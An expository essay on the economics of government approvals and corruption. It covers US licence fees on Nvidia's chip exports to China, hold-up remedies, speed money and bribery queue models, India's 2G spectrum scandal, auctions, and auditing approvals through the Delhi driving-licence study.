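The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because it fears they would help Chinese companies and the Chinese government develop advanced AI and military systems. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed weaker chips that the rules allowed, including the H20. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and for orders it had already placed with suppliers. It had designed the chip around the restrictions on China, so it could not easily sell the stock elsewhere.

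According to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the government began reviewing licence applications in late July and granted some in August. Officials said they expected 15% of the revenue. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia noted that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and warned investors that such a request could create legal risks. At the time, Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter if the politics allowed (Fortune, 2025), but its sales under those licences came to about $60 million.

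In late 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to vetted Chinese customers for a 25% fee. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang described the negotiation under oath on 1 December 2026. The Select Committee on the CCP published the interview three days later in *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump asked for 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%. Huang said Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

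Opponents in Congress say that the government is selling national security. There are also legal objections, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. A duty on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China would avoid the constitutional objection, at least in form. Nvidia's agreement to pay would be a weak defence, because the government can stop the sale.

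The H20 episode partly fits the theory of hold-up. The US government imposed the licence requirement after Nvidia had made the chips, and asked for a share four months later. But there is no evidence that officials introduced the requirement in order to ask for money. The government had been tightening these controls for several years, citing security. The H200 case fits less well, because Nvidia sells that chip around the world and knew about the 25% fee before it shipped any to China under the new policy. The fee looks more like an ordinary price for permission, since Nvidia could have refused it, as an investor can before building.

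A fee of this kind creates a different problem, because it gives the government a financial reason to approve exports it is supposed to screen for danger. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export licences pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the fee influenced him.

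By November 2026 companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the US government had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). But in July a US official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The chips also need import licences from China, which grants them case by case, and the first H200 deliveries under those licences came in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). A sale needs both licences (they are complementary approvals), so either government can block it.

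Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in one quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the 25% fee applied to all of those sales, the government's share was $600 million. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that a rule announced in November requires licences for AI chips going to five more countries. Suppliers that have already built up stock for those countries could end up in the same position Nvidia was in during April 2025.

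### What each remedy gives up

Klein and colleagues discuss common ownership as protection against hold-up, since a publisher that owns its press gains nothing by extracting money from the press's owner, which is itself. This remedy works poorly for approvals because an official who owns half a factory wants it to open whether or not it is safe. Under Suharto, people commonly paid for privileges with a share of the profits. Trump has said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give the government another reason to approve the company's exports.

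It is safer to change when the approver can refuse, or what a refusal costs the investor. In the example of a project that costs 60 and is worth 100, an equal split gives these results:

| Arrangement | Official takes | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One binding approval before any spending | 20 | 20 |
| Approval before each half of the spending | 35 | 5 |
| One approval after all the spending | 50 | −10, so he never builds |
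| Approval after the spending, with costs refunded on refusal | 20 | 20 |

A binding ruling in advance lets the investor learn the decision while he can still walk away. An official can still ask for a bribe, but he can't get as much. The ruling has to cover everything the project needs. India's factory licences came before owners ordered machines, but didn't cover the foreign currency needed to buy them. The drawback of ruling in advance is that officials have to decide from plans, before there is any wiring to inspect, and can't undo the ruling if they later learn that an approved chemical causes cancer.

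Staged approval gives officials more chances to stop a mistake as the project develops, but it also gives a corrupt official more chances to ask for money. In the table, the investor spends 30 after the first approval and needs a second before spending the remaining 30. At that point finishing the project is worth 70 more than abandoning it, and the official takes 35. The investor still builds because he makes 5, but he would not build a slightly less profitable project. Staged approval works best if the most demanding review comes early and later reviews can consider only what has changed.

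Under deemed approval, an application counts as granted if nobody decides by a deadline, so an official can't threaten endless delay. The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 makes this the normal rule for authorising service businesses, but lets countries depart from it for overriding reasons of public interest. An official can get round the deadline by refusing, so applicants also need written reasons and a right to appeal. He can also ask for more documents if each request restarts the clock, as it did in India. The rules can limit this by allowing only one request and pausing the clock while the applicant answers it.

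Deemed approval also gives officials a new way to take bribes, which is to do nothing. An official who would never sign for an unsafe building can take money to ignore the file until the deadline passes, then blame his workload. Auditors should therefore look first at approvals that nobody signed. Where a wrong approval could kill people or do permanent damage, silence should not count as consent, and an applicant whose decision is late should be able to take the case to another office.

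Compensating investors for late refusals lets officials still stop a project but makes that power much less useful for extortion. If the state must refund the investor's 60, he can refuse to pay a bribe without losing his money. His gain from approval is then only 40, the same as before he built. However, investors may take less care to avoid harmful projects, because taxpayers bear the loss. Refunding costs but not lost profits helps, as does paying nothing to an investor who hid a danger. Honest officials may also hesitate to refuse a project if the refund comes from their own department's budget, so it should come from a central fund.

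How much of the late check to keep depends on the harm it could prevent. Suppose the project has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and only an inspection after building can reveal this. If the danger would cost the public 1,000, the project is worth −10 on average without the inspection and 35 with an honest one, so it should not go ahead uninspected. If the danger would cost 200, the project is worth 30 without the inspection and 35 with it. An honest inspection then adds only 5, while one that frightens the investor away loses 30. In that case, a drafter could rely on the early ruling and let an inspector order repairs but not keep the building closed.

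## Setting the speed of approval: do bribes cut delay or create it?

An applicant who gets a binding answer before he builds still has to wait for it, and he may be willing to pay to shorten the wait. In the 1960s some scholars argued that such payments, known as speed money, did more good than harm in countries with slow governments. Their critics replied that officials were slow because people paid them to hurry. If the critics are right, a ministry that tolerates speed money makes everyone wait longer.

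### The case for speed money

Leff (1964) argued in *Economic Development Through Bureaucratic Corruption* that governments make mistakes and that a bribe may lead to a better result than the official decision. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1968 that a rigid, over-centralised bureaucracy does more harm to growth if it is honest than if it is corrupt.

*An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery* (Lui, 1985) put the argument in mathematical form. Suppose a farmer, a shopkeeper and a factory owner apply for the same permit on the same morning, and the clerk needs a day for each. If he draws lots, each waits two days on average. If he serves the highest briber first, the order depends on how much a day's delay costs each of them. The farmer would pay up to $10 to move from third place to second, so the shopkeeper has to pay about $10 to stay ahead of him. The shopkeeper would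 pay up to $40 more for first place, so the factory owner has to pay about $50.

| Applicant | Cost of a day's wait ($) | Waiting cost if the clerk draws lots ($) | Waiting cost with bribes ($) | Bribe ($) | Total with bribes ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Shopkeeper | 40 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Factory owner | 90 | 180 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| All three | | 280 | 200 | 60 | 260 |

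Bribery cuts the cost of waiting from $280 to $200, and the clerk doesn't need to know how urgent each case is. But the farmer and the shopkeeper are each $10 worse off than if the clerk had drawn lots.

In Lui's full model, applicants arrive at random times and choose a bribe before they see the queue. They know what their own time is worth and how much the value of time varies among applicants. A newcomer who pays more than the person at the window takes his place. If m applicants arrive each day, the clerk can handle u a day, and q is the share of applicants who join the queue and pay more than you, you can expect to spend

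W = 1 / [u(1 − mq/u)²]

days in the office. With eight arrivals a day and a clerk who can handle ten, the highest briber leaves after a tenth of a day and someone who pays nothing waits two and a half days. The average is half a day, the same as if the clerk served people in order of arrival. Bribes change who waits but not how long people wait on average.

Suppose a day is worth anything from nothing to $800 to these applicants, with every value equally likely. The formulas in an earlier draft, *An Equilibrium Queueing Model of Bribery* (Lui, 1983), imply that bribery cuts their waiting costs from $1,600 to about $810 a day. But they also pay about $1,580 in bribes, so they are worse off as a group. Bribery is efficient here only if the clerk's gain counts as much as anyone else's.

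The clerk can also choose how fast to work. If the permit is worth $400 to each applicant, Lui's formulas give these results:

| Applicants the clerk can handle per day | Daily bribes for places in the queue ($) | Daily bribes if he also sets a minimum bribe ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,265 | 1,442 |
| 10 | 1,581 | 1,803 |
| 16 | 182 | 2,582 |

If the clerk is very slow, the most impatient applicants, who would have paid the most, don't join the queue. If he is very fast, the queue is short and few people will pay much to jump it. Without a minimum bribe, he earns the most by handling ten applicants a day. A clerk who handles eight therefore has a reason to speed up, but one who handles sixteen can collect almost nine times as much by slowing down.

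Lui emphasises the first case. He assumes a clerk who dislikes effort would do nothing without bribes, so bribery can only speed him up. That assumption suits an office where nobody checks whether the staff work. If a supervisor already makes the clerk handle sixteen applications a day, allowing bribes gives him a reason to find excuses for delay.

With a minimum bribe, the clerk always gains by working faster, because applicants will pay more for a permit they can get quickly. Service is fast at sixteen a day, but he charges everyone at least $300 for a permit worth $400 and so keeps most of the benefit.

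### Officials who choose the delay

India's Santhanam Committee reported in 1964 that speed money had become fairly common for licences and permits (reprinted in IAS Exam Portal's *Gist of Important National Administrative Committees Report*). The people who paid generally wanted nothing unlawful, but some staff habitually left files untouched until somebody paid. A senior civil servant told the committee that subordinates would inform an applicant that his order had been passed, then keep the order until he paid them. In that case, the bribe only ended a delay that the staff had created.

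The committee called speed money one of the most serious causes of delay, though it thought slow procedures had also encouraged the practice. It doubted that businesses spent so much on entertainment and go-betweens only to get things done quickly. This was testimony rather than measurement, but the economist Gunnar Myrdal relied on it in *Asian Drama* (1968) when he argued that officials deliberately cause delays to attract bribes. Lui wrote his model to test that argument.

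Bardhan points out that in Lui's model both sides keep their word and applicants can't raise their offers after newcomers arrive. A real clerk could take the factory owner's $50 and then ask for another $50. Bardhan also reports that a high official in New Delhi told a friend he wasn't sure he could move a file faster but could stop one immediately. When a file needs many signatures, one official can take a bribe to stop blocking it but can't promise a quick decision.

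Officials may also create red tape to find out who wants something most. *A Theory of Misgovernance* (Banerjee, 1997) considers goods such as hospital beds, which many people value at more than they can pay. Suppose a clinic has ten places. Five urgent patients value a place at $500, ten others value it at $200, and nobody can pay more than $100. The ministry will punish the official if an urgent patient doesn't get a place, but it can't see how he sorts the patients.

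An honest official could sell guaranteed places for $100 and give away the other five by lottery. A less urgent patient would gain $100 from buying a guaranteed place and the same on average from an even chance of a free one, so he has no reason to pretend his case is urgent.

Suppose a corrupt official wants $100 from everyone who gets a place, and a place is worth $200 to a less urgent patient. A guaranteed place would leave that patient $100 better off, but an even chance of getting one is worth only $50, so the less urgent patients would now claim to be urgent. The official can stop them by making the guaranteed places $50 more unpleasant to get, for example by rejecting forms for trivial errors. He then collects $1,000 instead of $500, and the urgent patients together suffer $250 worth of pointless trouble.

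The red tape comes partly from the ministry's target. If the ministry didn't care who got the places, the official could charge everyone $100 and draw lots. Banerjee concludes that strong penalties for choosing the wrong people can increase red tape when nobody penalises officials for wasting applicants' time. The model applies less well to firms with plenty of cash, because officials can sort them by price. *The Pitfalls of a Partially Honest Bureaucracy* gives another reason for delay. If applicants can try again after a refusal and only some officials are honest, the dishonest ones may delay permits or give them to the wrong people to collect more in bribes.

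### What firms report

*Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?* (Kaufmann and Wei, 1999) tested whether firms that pay more bribes lose less time to officials. Kaufmann and Wei expected the opposite, because an official who can adjust the delay for each firm will threaten longer delays for firms that can pay more. He might threaten a bakery with a 20-day delay and a hotel with 60 days. If the bakery pays $100 and waits 10 days, and the hotel pays $1,000 and waits 20, both have shortened their waits, but the hotel has paid more and still waits longer.

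Kaufmann and Wei's main survey covered about 2,800 firms in 58 countries. Managers rated, on seven-point scales, how common irregular payments were and how much of their time senior managers spent dealing with officials. Within the same country, managers who rated bribery one point higher rated time spent with officials 0.27 points higher on average. The difference was 0.17 points after Kaufmann and Wei accounted for industry, size, foreign ownership and regulation. The link was at least as strong in East Asia, where some writers had thought bribery did less harm.

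The World Bank asked 3,866 firms in 73 countries what percentage of their time senior managers spent negotiating with officials over laws and regulations. That share was about two percentage points higher for each step up a six-point scale of how often firms paid bribes.

A manager who dislikes the government might exaggerate both problems. To check this, Kaufmann and Wei measured how much more each manager complained about things like roads and power cuts than other managers in the same country did (a variable they named "Kvetch"). Controlling for this weakened the link a little in the first survey and hardly at all in the second.

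A more serious weakness is that the surveys recorded how common managers said bribes were, not how much their own firms had paid, so Kaufmann and Wei had to assume that managers who said bribes were common were paying more themselves. Time spent with officials also doesn't measure how long a firm waits for a permit. A manager might spend three afternoons negotiating a bribe and get his permit a month sooner.

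*Deals and Delays* (Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, 2016) uses better data for this question, from the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys in 107 countries. Firms reported how many days a particular application took and whether anyone had requested or expected an informal payment or gift for it. About 19% of those applying for construction permits said someone had. Freund and colleagues compared firms in the same country, industry and year, and accounted for differences such as size, age and productivity.

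| Application | Firms compared | Wait where an official requested or expected a bribe, relative to other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 2,763 | 1.53 times as long |
| Operating licence | 4,696 | 1.56 times |
| Electrical connection | 3,674 | 1.45 times |
| Customs clearance for imports | 403 | 1.36 times |
| Customs clearance for exports | 393 | 1.15 times |

For a construction permit, the difference was about 33 days. (The customs figures come only from some countries in the Middle East and North Africa.)

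Because some firms may have more complicated business with the government, Freund and colleagues also compared different applications by the same firm, such as an operating licence for which an official wanted a bribe and a phone connection for which nobody did. After adjusting for the usual differences between services, they found that applications with bribe requests took about 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as those without.

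Bribe requests were associated with longer waits even among the firms that got their permits fastest. If speed money worked well for a favoured few, they should have been associated with shorter waits in this group. There was also no sign that bribes helped more in countries where the official procedure took over 200 days, where Leff's argument should apply best.

These results count against the claim that bribery makes offices faster, but they don't prove that bribe requests cause delay. A firm that has already waited three months has had more chances to meet an official who wants money. Comparing applications by the same firm doesn't rule out other causes of delay, such as an unusually difficult building. Firms that expected the worst treatment may never have applied. Freund and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't claim to show causation.

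The survey question also combines firms that paid with firms that refused. If those that paid waited 20 days and those that refused waited 80, paying would have saved 60 days, even though both groups might have waited longer than firms that weren't asked for a bribe. An experiment with driving licences in Delhi avoids some of these problems because the researchers gave randomly chosen applicants a reason to hurry.

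Freund and colleagues suggest that firms wait, even when both sides know a bribe will end the delay, because officials and firms lack information about each other. An official may not know how urgently a firm needs its permit, and a firm that holds out for two weeks gives him a reason to lower his price.

### A published express fee

A ministry can charge applicants for faster service without letting officials keep the money. People in a hurry would still go first, which is the main benefit of Lui's queue. But the work itself may not get faster, as Lui notes, because clerks who don't keep the payments have less reason to speed up. Paying clerks for each completed case would give them a reason to work faster, provided that ordinary cases count as much as express ones and somebody checks the decisions.

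The fee can harm people who don't pay it. Suppose express applicants always go first in the office with eight arrivals a day and a clerk who can handle ten. If a quarter of applicants pay, ordinary applicants spend an average of 0.625 days in the office, compared with 0.5 if nobody pays. If three-quarters pay, ordinary applicants spend 1.25 days, and even express applicants spend 0.25. Many express applicants will then be paying mainly to avoid the slow queue that other express applicants have created.

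The US immigration service sells premium processing to employers seeking work visas for foreign workers. For many petitions it promises to act within 15 business days or refund the fee, which is a little under $3,000, though asking for more documents counts as acting. In 2017 it suspended the service for H-1B visas, which go to skilled workers, because so many employers were paying that its staff couldn't get to older petitions.

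Spending the fees on staff can prevent this. In the example where a quarter of applicants pay, raising the office's capacity from ten cases a day to eleven would cut the ordinary wait to about 0.41 days, less than before the express service existed. Since the fees also give the ministry a reason to keep the ordinary queue slow, a drafter should set a deadline for ordinary applications, limit how many express applications the office accepts, and publish both waiting times. (A trial in Bangladesh went further and gave officials regular scorecards of their delays.)

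The fee also favours people with money. A farmer who needs a passport to visit his dying mother may value speed more than a banker going on holiday, but the banker can pay more. The office should have a free urgent service for cases like the farmer's, with a short list of acceptable reasons so that officials have little discretion to use in exchange for bribes.

### Making it legal to pay

In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser at India's finance ministry, proposed making it legal to pay a bribe for something the payer was already entitled to. Taking the bribe would remain a crime, with a heavier penalty, and a convicted official would have to return the money. If both sides have broken the law, neither wants to report the other. Under Basu's rule, somebody who had paid a $50 bribe for a passport could collect it, report the clerk and get the $50 back. Clerks who expected this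 would be less likely to ask for bribes.

Klaus Abbink and three colleagues tested immunity for bribe payers in a laboratory game in 2014. Immunity could greatly reduce demands for bribes, but it worked less well when the payer had little to gain financially by reporting or when the official could retaliate. Retaliation is a serious problem for a builder who will need the same office next year. Courts must also be able to tell whether the payer was entitled to the permit, or immunity would protect people who bribe their way past a safety check. India adopted a narrower version in 2018, making it a crime to pay a bribe unless an official had compelled the payment and the payer reported it within seven days.

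The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials, but has an exception for payments that speed up routine actions such as processing a visa. The exception depends on the payment's purpose, not its size, and the payment may still be illegal in the country where it is made. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 has no such exception, although prosecutors can decide that a small case isn't worth pursuing. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the US law, and in June the Justice Department issued guidelines that focus enforcement on serious misconduct.

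The American exception makes sense if officials don't create the delay to collect money. If they do, each firm that pays gives them a reason to delay the next one. Kaufmann and Wei accept that a single firm in a corrupt country may do better by paying, but they argue that firms as a group gain from a law against such payments, because an official who knows that a firm can't pay has less reason to delay its application.

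## Allocating a limited number of approvals: auctions and official choice after India's 2G case

An express fee changes who gets a passport first, but everyone entitled to one still gets it. When the number of approvals is limited, many qualified applicants will never get one. For example, two mobile networks can't use the same radio frequencies in the same place without interfering with each other, and a park may have room for only five kiosks. Somebody has to choose who gets the approvals, and the method of choosing largely determines who gets the rent.

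Suppose forty vendors want the five kiosks. A kiosk is worth more than $10,000 a year to the five keenest vendors, $9,000 to the sixth and less to the rest. If an official picks the winners, the winners keep the rent unless he demands a share, and vendors may waste much of it competing for his favour. If the city serves whoever applies first, a vendor with a friend in the parks office can learn when applications open, and may pay for the tip. If an official runs a lottery honestly, he has nothing to sell, but the lottery attracts extra entries. With a one-in-eight chance of winning, a vendor who values a kiosk at $8,000 gains nearly $1,000 by also entering his cousin's name. In an auction, bidding stops when the sixth-keenest vendor drops out at $9,000. The city collects $45,000, and each winner keeps only the value of the kiosk to him above $9,000.

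### 122 licences in one day

In January 2008 India's Department of Telecommunications awarded licences for 2G mobile service, the generation used mainly for calls and texts. Each licence covered one of 22 regions and entitled its holder to a block of radio spectrum there. Licences for all 22 regions cost Rs 16.58 billion, a price set by bidding in 2001. *The Impact of Corruption on Consumer Markets* (Sukhtankar, 2014) reports that India had 6 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2002 and 150 million four years later. By October 2007, 46 companies had filed 575 licence applications.

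That August, the telecom regulator had recommended that the government set no limit on the number of licences. It also advised against auctioning 2G spectrum, although it admitted that the 2001 price was no longer realistic. On 24 September the department announced that it would accept applications until 1 October, but it later decided to consider only those that had arrived by 25 September, according to *Issue of Licences and Allocation of 2G Spectrum* (2010), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG).

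According to the Supreme Court of India, the telecom minister, Andimuthu Raja, made that decision on 2 November, and it helped some property companies that had applied on 24 September. The prime minister wrote to him the same day, asking him to reconsider the old price and the case for an auction. Raja replied within hours that an auction would be unfair to newcomers, because existing operators had received their spectrum without a separate charge. The finance ministry also questioned the price, without success.

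The department kept the earlier cut-off secret until 10 January 2008. That afternoon it told applicants to collect their letters of intent within the hour. Until then it had ranked applications by the date they arrived. Now it ranked companies by how soon they paid and met the other conditions, for which the rules allowed 15 days, though it still called the process first come, first served. Some companies came with bank drafts they had obtained before the announcement. As a result, some firms that had applied in 2004 or 2006 ended up behind firms that had applied in August or September 2007.

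The Department of Telecommunications issued 122 licences. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) found that 85 went to ineligible companies. These companies were all new to telecoms, and by the end of 2009 none had started service on the scale its licences required. The CAG called this hoarding. Critics had made the same complaint about factory licences forty years earlier.

### How the auditor estimated the loss

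The CAG estimated how much revenue the government had forgone. It took four possible prices for a national set of licences, scaled each up to cover everything the department had allocated, and subtracted the amount the government had received.

| Source of the price | Loss on the 122 licences (Rs billion) | Loss on 35 dual-technology licences (Rs billion) | Loss on extra spectrum for existing operators (Rs billion) | Total (Rs billion) |
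|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares in Swan Telecom | 332 | 124 | 120 | 577 |
| An offer from the applicant S Tel | 390 | 146 | 138 | 674 |
| Sale of shares in Unitech's telecom company | 404 | 151 | 141 | 696 |
| The 2010 auction of 3G spectrum | 1,025 | 372 | 370 | 1,766 |

(Dual-technology licences let an operator that used one of the two main mobile standards use the other as well.)

The last total, usually quoted as Rs 1.76 trillion, became the best known. Only 58% of it concerned the 122 licences. It is also the least convincing of the four, because 3G networks could sell data services that 2G networks could not, and the 3G auction took place two years later. The auditor called all these losses "presumptive" and said only a real auction could have revealed the price.

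The lower estimates have problems too. S Tel had offered Rs 137.5 billion over ten years for a national licence and said it would raise its bid if anyone outbid it. The offer is good evidence that the official price was too low, but the department said it came with unacceptable conditions, and S Tel withdrew it in 2010.

The Norwegian company Telenor paid Rs 61.2 billion for 67.25% of Unitech's telecom company, implying that the whole company was worth Rs 91 billion. The auditor attributed nearly all of that value to the licences, though it also described the payment as an infusion of capital. If Telenor's money went into the company in return for new shares, Rs 61.2 billion of the Rs 91 billion was Telenor's own cash. The rest of the company, including the licences, would then have been worth about Rs 30 billion, less than twice what Unitech paid for the licences. The government almost certainly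 sold too cheaply, but the estimates don't establish by how much.

### Cancelled licences and acquitted defendants

On 2 February 2012 the Supreme Court of India cancelled all 122 licences and ordered the government to auction new ones. It found the process arbitrary and unconstitutional, and said that Raja had wanted to favour some companies at public expense. It also criticised first-come, first-served allocation in general, because anyone with access to officials can learn early that a licence will be available and get to the front of the queue. But the judges said their findings should not influence the criminal trials.

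In those trials, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigative agency, alleged that the favours were part of a corrupt bargain. Business Standard reports the CBI's claim that Rs 2 billion had passed from the DB Group to a television channel, Kalaignar TV, as a kickback for Swan's licences. On 21 December 2017 a special court acquitted Raja and all the other defendants. Judge O. P. Saini found no evidence of a crime in the choice of cut-off date or the handling of the queue. Global Anticorruption Blog's *India's 2G Spectrum Case* (2018) quotes him as writing that "a huge scam was seen by everyone when there was none". Frontline's *The verdict* calls his conclusion bizarre given how seriously the Supreme Court had taken the case.

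The two results are compatible on the main point, because a court can cancel a licence that officials allocated unfairly, but needs proof beyond reasonable doubt of a crime to convict them. The courts have established that the allocation was unlawful, while the trial court rejected the allegation that anyone took a bribe for it. The CBI appealed in 2018. In March 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the appeal, without ruling on guilt. It said that the acquittal contained contradictions and that the evidence needed a fresh look.

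The acquittals did not restore the licences. One former licensee asked for the return of the Rs 14.5 billion it had paid for licences in 21 regions, but the Supreme Court of India (2022) refused the claim.

### Did mobile customers suffer?

Sukhtankar tested whether the allocation made mobile service worse. Ineligible companies had received more licences in some regions than in others, apparently because the armed forces' use of the spectrum varied by region. He compared the regions with more of these licences to those with fewer, before and after January 2008, much as Aghion and colleagues had compared industries before and after delicensing.

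The difference in subscribers between the groups was close to zero, and the first-year estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 2–3%. Prices and minutes of use did not differ consistently either, though those data covered only four broad groups of regions. Some measures of call quality improved slightly more in the regions with more questionable licences.

Resale may explain this. The law forbade companies to sell licences directly, but investors could buy into the companies that held them. By Sukhtankar's count, 83 of the 122 licences ended up with a different firm, often an experienced one such as Telenor. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can trade rights easily, they will reach whoever can use them best, regardless of who gets them first. Similarly, an obscure group won the right to run a mobile network on Cape Cod in an American lottery and promptly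 sold it to Southwestern Bell.

Trade doesn't always work so well. Sukhtankar cites the auction theorist Paul Milgrom, who wrote that American wireless companies could not quickly fix a fragmented initial distribution by trading. Sukhtankar therefore gives competition some of the credit in India. The average number of operators in a region rose from 6.6 to 12.2, so a new owner who had overpaid could not easily pass the cost on to customers.

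The study cannot show whether an auction would have served customers better. Every region had at least one licence that went to an ineligible company, so Sukhtankar could only compare regions with more of these licences to regions with fewer. His data end in December 2010, and the auditor found that the new entrants were badly behind schedule a year earlier. Customers may have noticed little difference because much of the new spectrum was not yet in use. He also wrote before the acquittals and treats the bribery as established. The acquittals affect his second measure of corruption, which relied on criminal charges, but not his first, which used the auditor's list of ineligible companies.

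Taxpayers lost money even if customers did not. Sukhtankar estimates the government's loss at around $14.4 billion, but he bases this on the Swan share sale, so the estimate has some of the same weaknesses as the auditor's figures.

### Auctions and their exceptions

After the cancellations, the government asked the Supreme Court of India whether it now had to auction every natural resource. In September 2012 the court answered that it did not. The constitution requires the state to distribute resources for the common good, and the judges said that raising the most money is only one way to do that. They gave the example of mineral exploration, where a company won't spend heavily on a search if it must then bid against everyone else for whatever it finds. Officials who choose a method other than an auction still have to treat applicants fairly, and courts can overturn an arbitrary choice.

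The first spectrum auction, in November 2012, raised about Rs 94 billion, roughly a third of what officials had hoped for. The government had set high reserve prices (the lowest bids it would accept), and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai. Vantage Asia's *2G spectrum auctions* reports that operators had already complained to the Supreme Court that the department was holding back some of the spectrum from the cancelled licences, and that this artificial scarcity kept reserve prices high. The operators stood to gain from cheaper spectrum, but a seller can earn more by selling less. If the sixth kiosk vendor would pay $9,000 and the ninth only $5,000, a city earns $45,000 from five kiosks and $40,000 from eight, even if the park has room for eight. After the government cut reserve prices, an auction in February 2014 raised more than six times as much as the first.

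In 2014 the Supreme Court found that officials had also allocated coal mines arbitrarily, but it repeated that auctions were not compulsory, in a passage that TERI's *The Mineral Development and Regulation Framework in India* reprints. The government still chose to auction mines, starting in 2015. For mines that supplied power stations, it wanted cheap electricity more than revenue, so it first asked companies to bid the lowest coal price they would accept in setting their electricity charges. An auction can therefore award approvals on a criterion other than the highest payment, as long as officials can measure that criterion.

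The Telecommunications Act of 2023 makes auctions the normal way to assign spectrum but lists exceptions, including defence, disaster management, weather forecasting and several satellite services. The government can add to the list if it considers an auction unsuitable for technical or economic reasons. Officials could use this broad power to favour someone.

The argument for exempting satellite spectrum from auctions is that several operators can often share the same frequencies, so the government may not need to choose among them. It can charge every qualified operator the same published fee. India's large mobile companies objected that satellite firms would compete with them without bidding for spectrum. In May 2025 the regulator recommended a charge of 4% of revenue, with an extra fee for urban customers. The regulator and the telecom department still disagreed about the terms at the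 end of that year.

### Where auctions fail

Auctions work badly with few bidders. If only six vendors can afford to bid for the five kiosks, five of them can pay the sixth $5,000 to stay away, then buy the kiosks at the reserve price. India's auditor said in 2016 that it could not be sure there had been real competition for 11 of the first 29 coal mines auctioned, because companies in the same group had been able to bid for the same mine. A corrupt official can also help a favoured bidder by leaking rivals' sealed bids or writing conditions that only that bidder meets.

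Bidders may also pay too much. Suppose a mine is worth $100 million, and five companies estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. If each bids up to its own estimate, the most optimistic company wins at $110 million, when the last rival drops out, and loses $10 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. The winner may then ask the government to change the terms, as Indian telecom companies did in the 1990s after bidding more than they could pay. In 1999 the government let them pay a share of their revenue instead of the fixed fees they had promised.

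Auctions also shut out people who would make good use of an approval but can't raise the money. A government can give small firms a discount or let them pay in instalments, but this may encourage reckless bids. In 1996 the American company NextWave bid $4.7 billion, payable in instalments, for mobile licences reserved for smaller firms. It went bankrupt in 1998, and litigation kept much of the spectrum out of use for years.

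Auctions cause the most serious problem when an approval is supposed to protect people, because a firm that spends less on safety can bid more. Suppose two firms want the only permit for a chemical plant, which would earn either of them $100 million before safety costs. The careful firm would spend $30 million on safety, so it can bid up to $70 million. The careless firm would spend only $5 million, so it can bid up to $95 million and win. Resale has the same weakness, since the careless firm could also outbid the careful one for a permit that is being resold. Resale may have helped India's mobile customers, but a permit for explosives should not pass to a buyer nobody has checked.

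Officials have no reason to limit the number of approvals that exist only for safety, such as India's explosives licences. If there is also a real shortage, such as room for only one plant beside a river, officials should test the applicants first and then hold an auction among those who pass. An auction alone would not have stopped 85 of India's 2G licences from going to ineligible companies, because somebody would still have had to check the companies' papers. An official who runs the test can take a bribe from one applicant to disqualify another, so applicants need time to appeal before the bidding starts.

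## Testing whether approvals still keep out the unqualified

A safety test before an auction is useful only if careless firms fail it, and an office's own records can't show whether they do. An examiner who takes money to pass a careless firm will record that the firm passed. Somebody independent of the office has to repeat some of its tests to find out whether careless firms are being approved.

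A reviewer can re-examine a random sample of the applicants the office approved. She can also send in test applicants who ought to fail, such as a man who can't drive and asks for a driving licence. The two methods measure different things. Let q be the share of applicants who are qualified, a the office's approval rate for them, and b its approval rate for everyone else. The share of approved applicants who are unqualified is then

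(1 − q)b / [(1 − q)b + qa].

Suppose 95% of applicants are qualified and the office approves everybody. A reviewer who re-examines its approvals will find only 5% of them wrong, which looks respectable, but if she sends in ten unqualified test applicants, all ten will be approved. Approval keeps out the unqualified only if a, the share of qualified applicants approved, is well above b, the share of unqualified applicants approved. Test applicants reveal b directly, though only for the faults she thought to try. She should also re-examine some refusals, because an office that extorts money will turn away people who qualify.

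### Driving licences in Delhi

*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) used both methods. Between October 2004 and April 2005, the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, followed 822 men who wanted a driving licence in Delhi. (All the women in a pilot study had dropped out.) The researchers randomly divided the men into three groups. They offered one group a bonus of Rs 2,000, over a third of a typical month's pay, for getting a permanent licence within 31 days of the temporary one (the legal minimum was 30). They offered the second group up to 15 free driving lessons straight away. The third was a comparison group.

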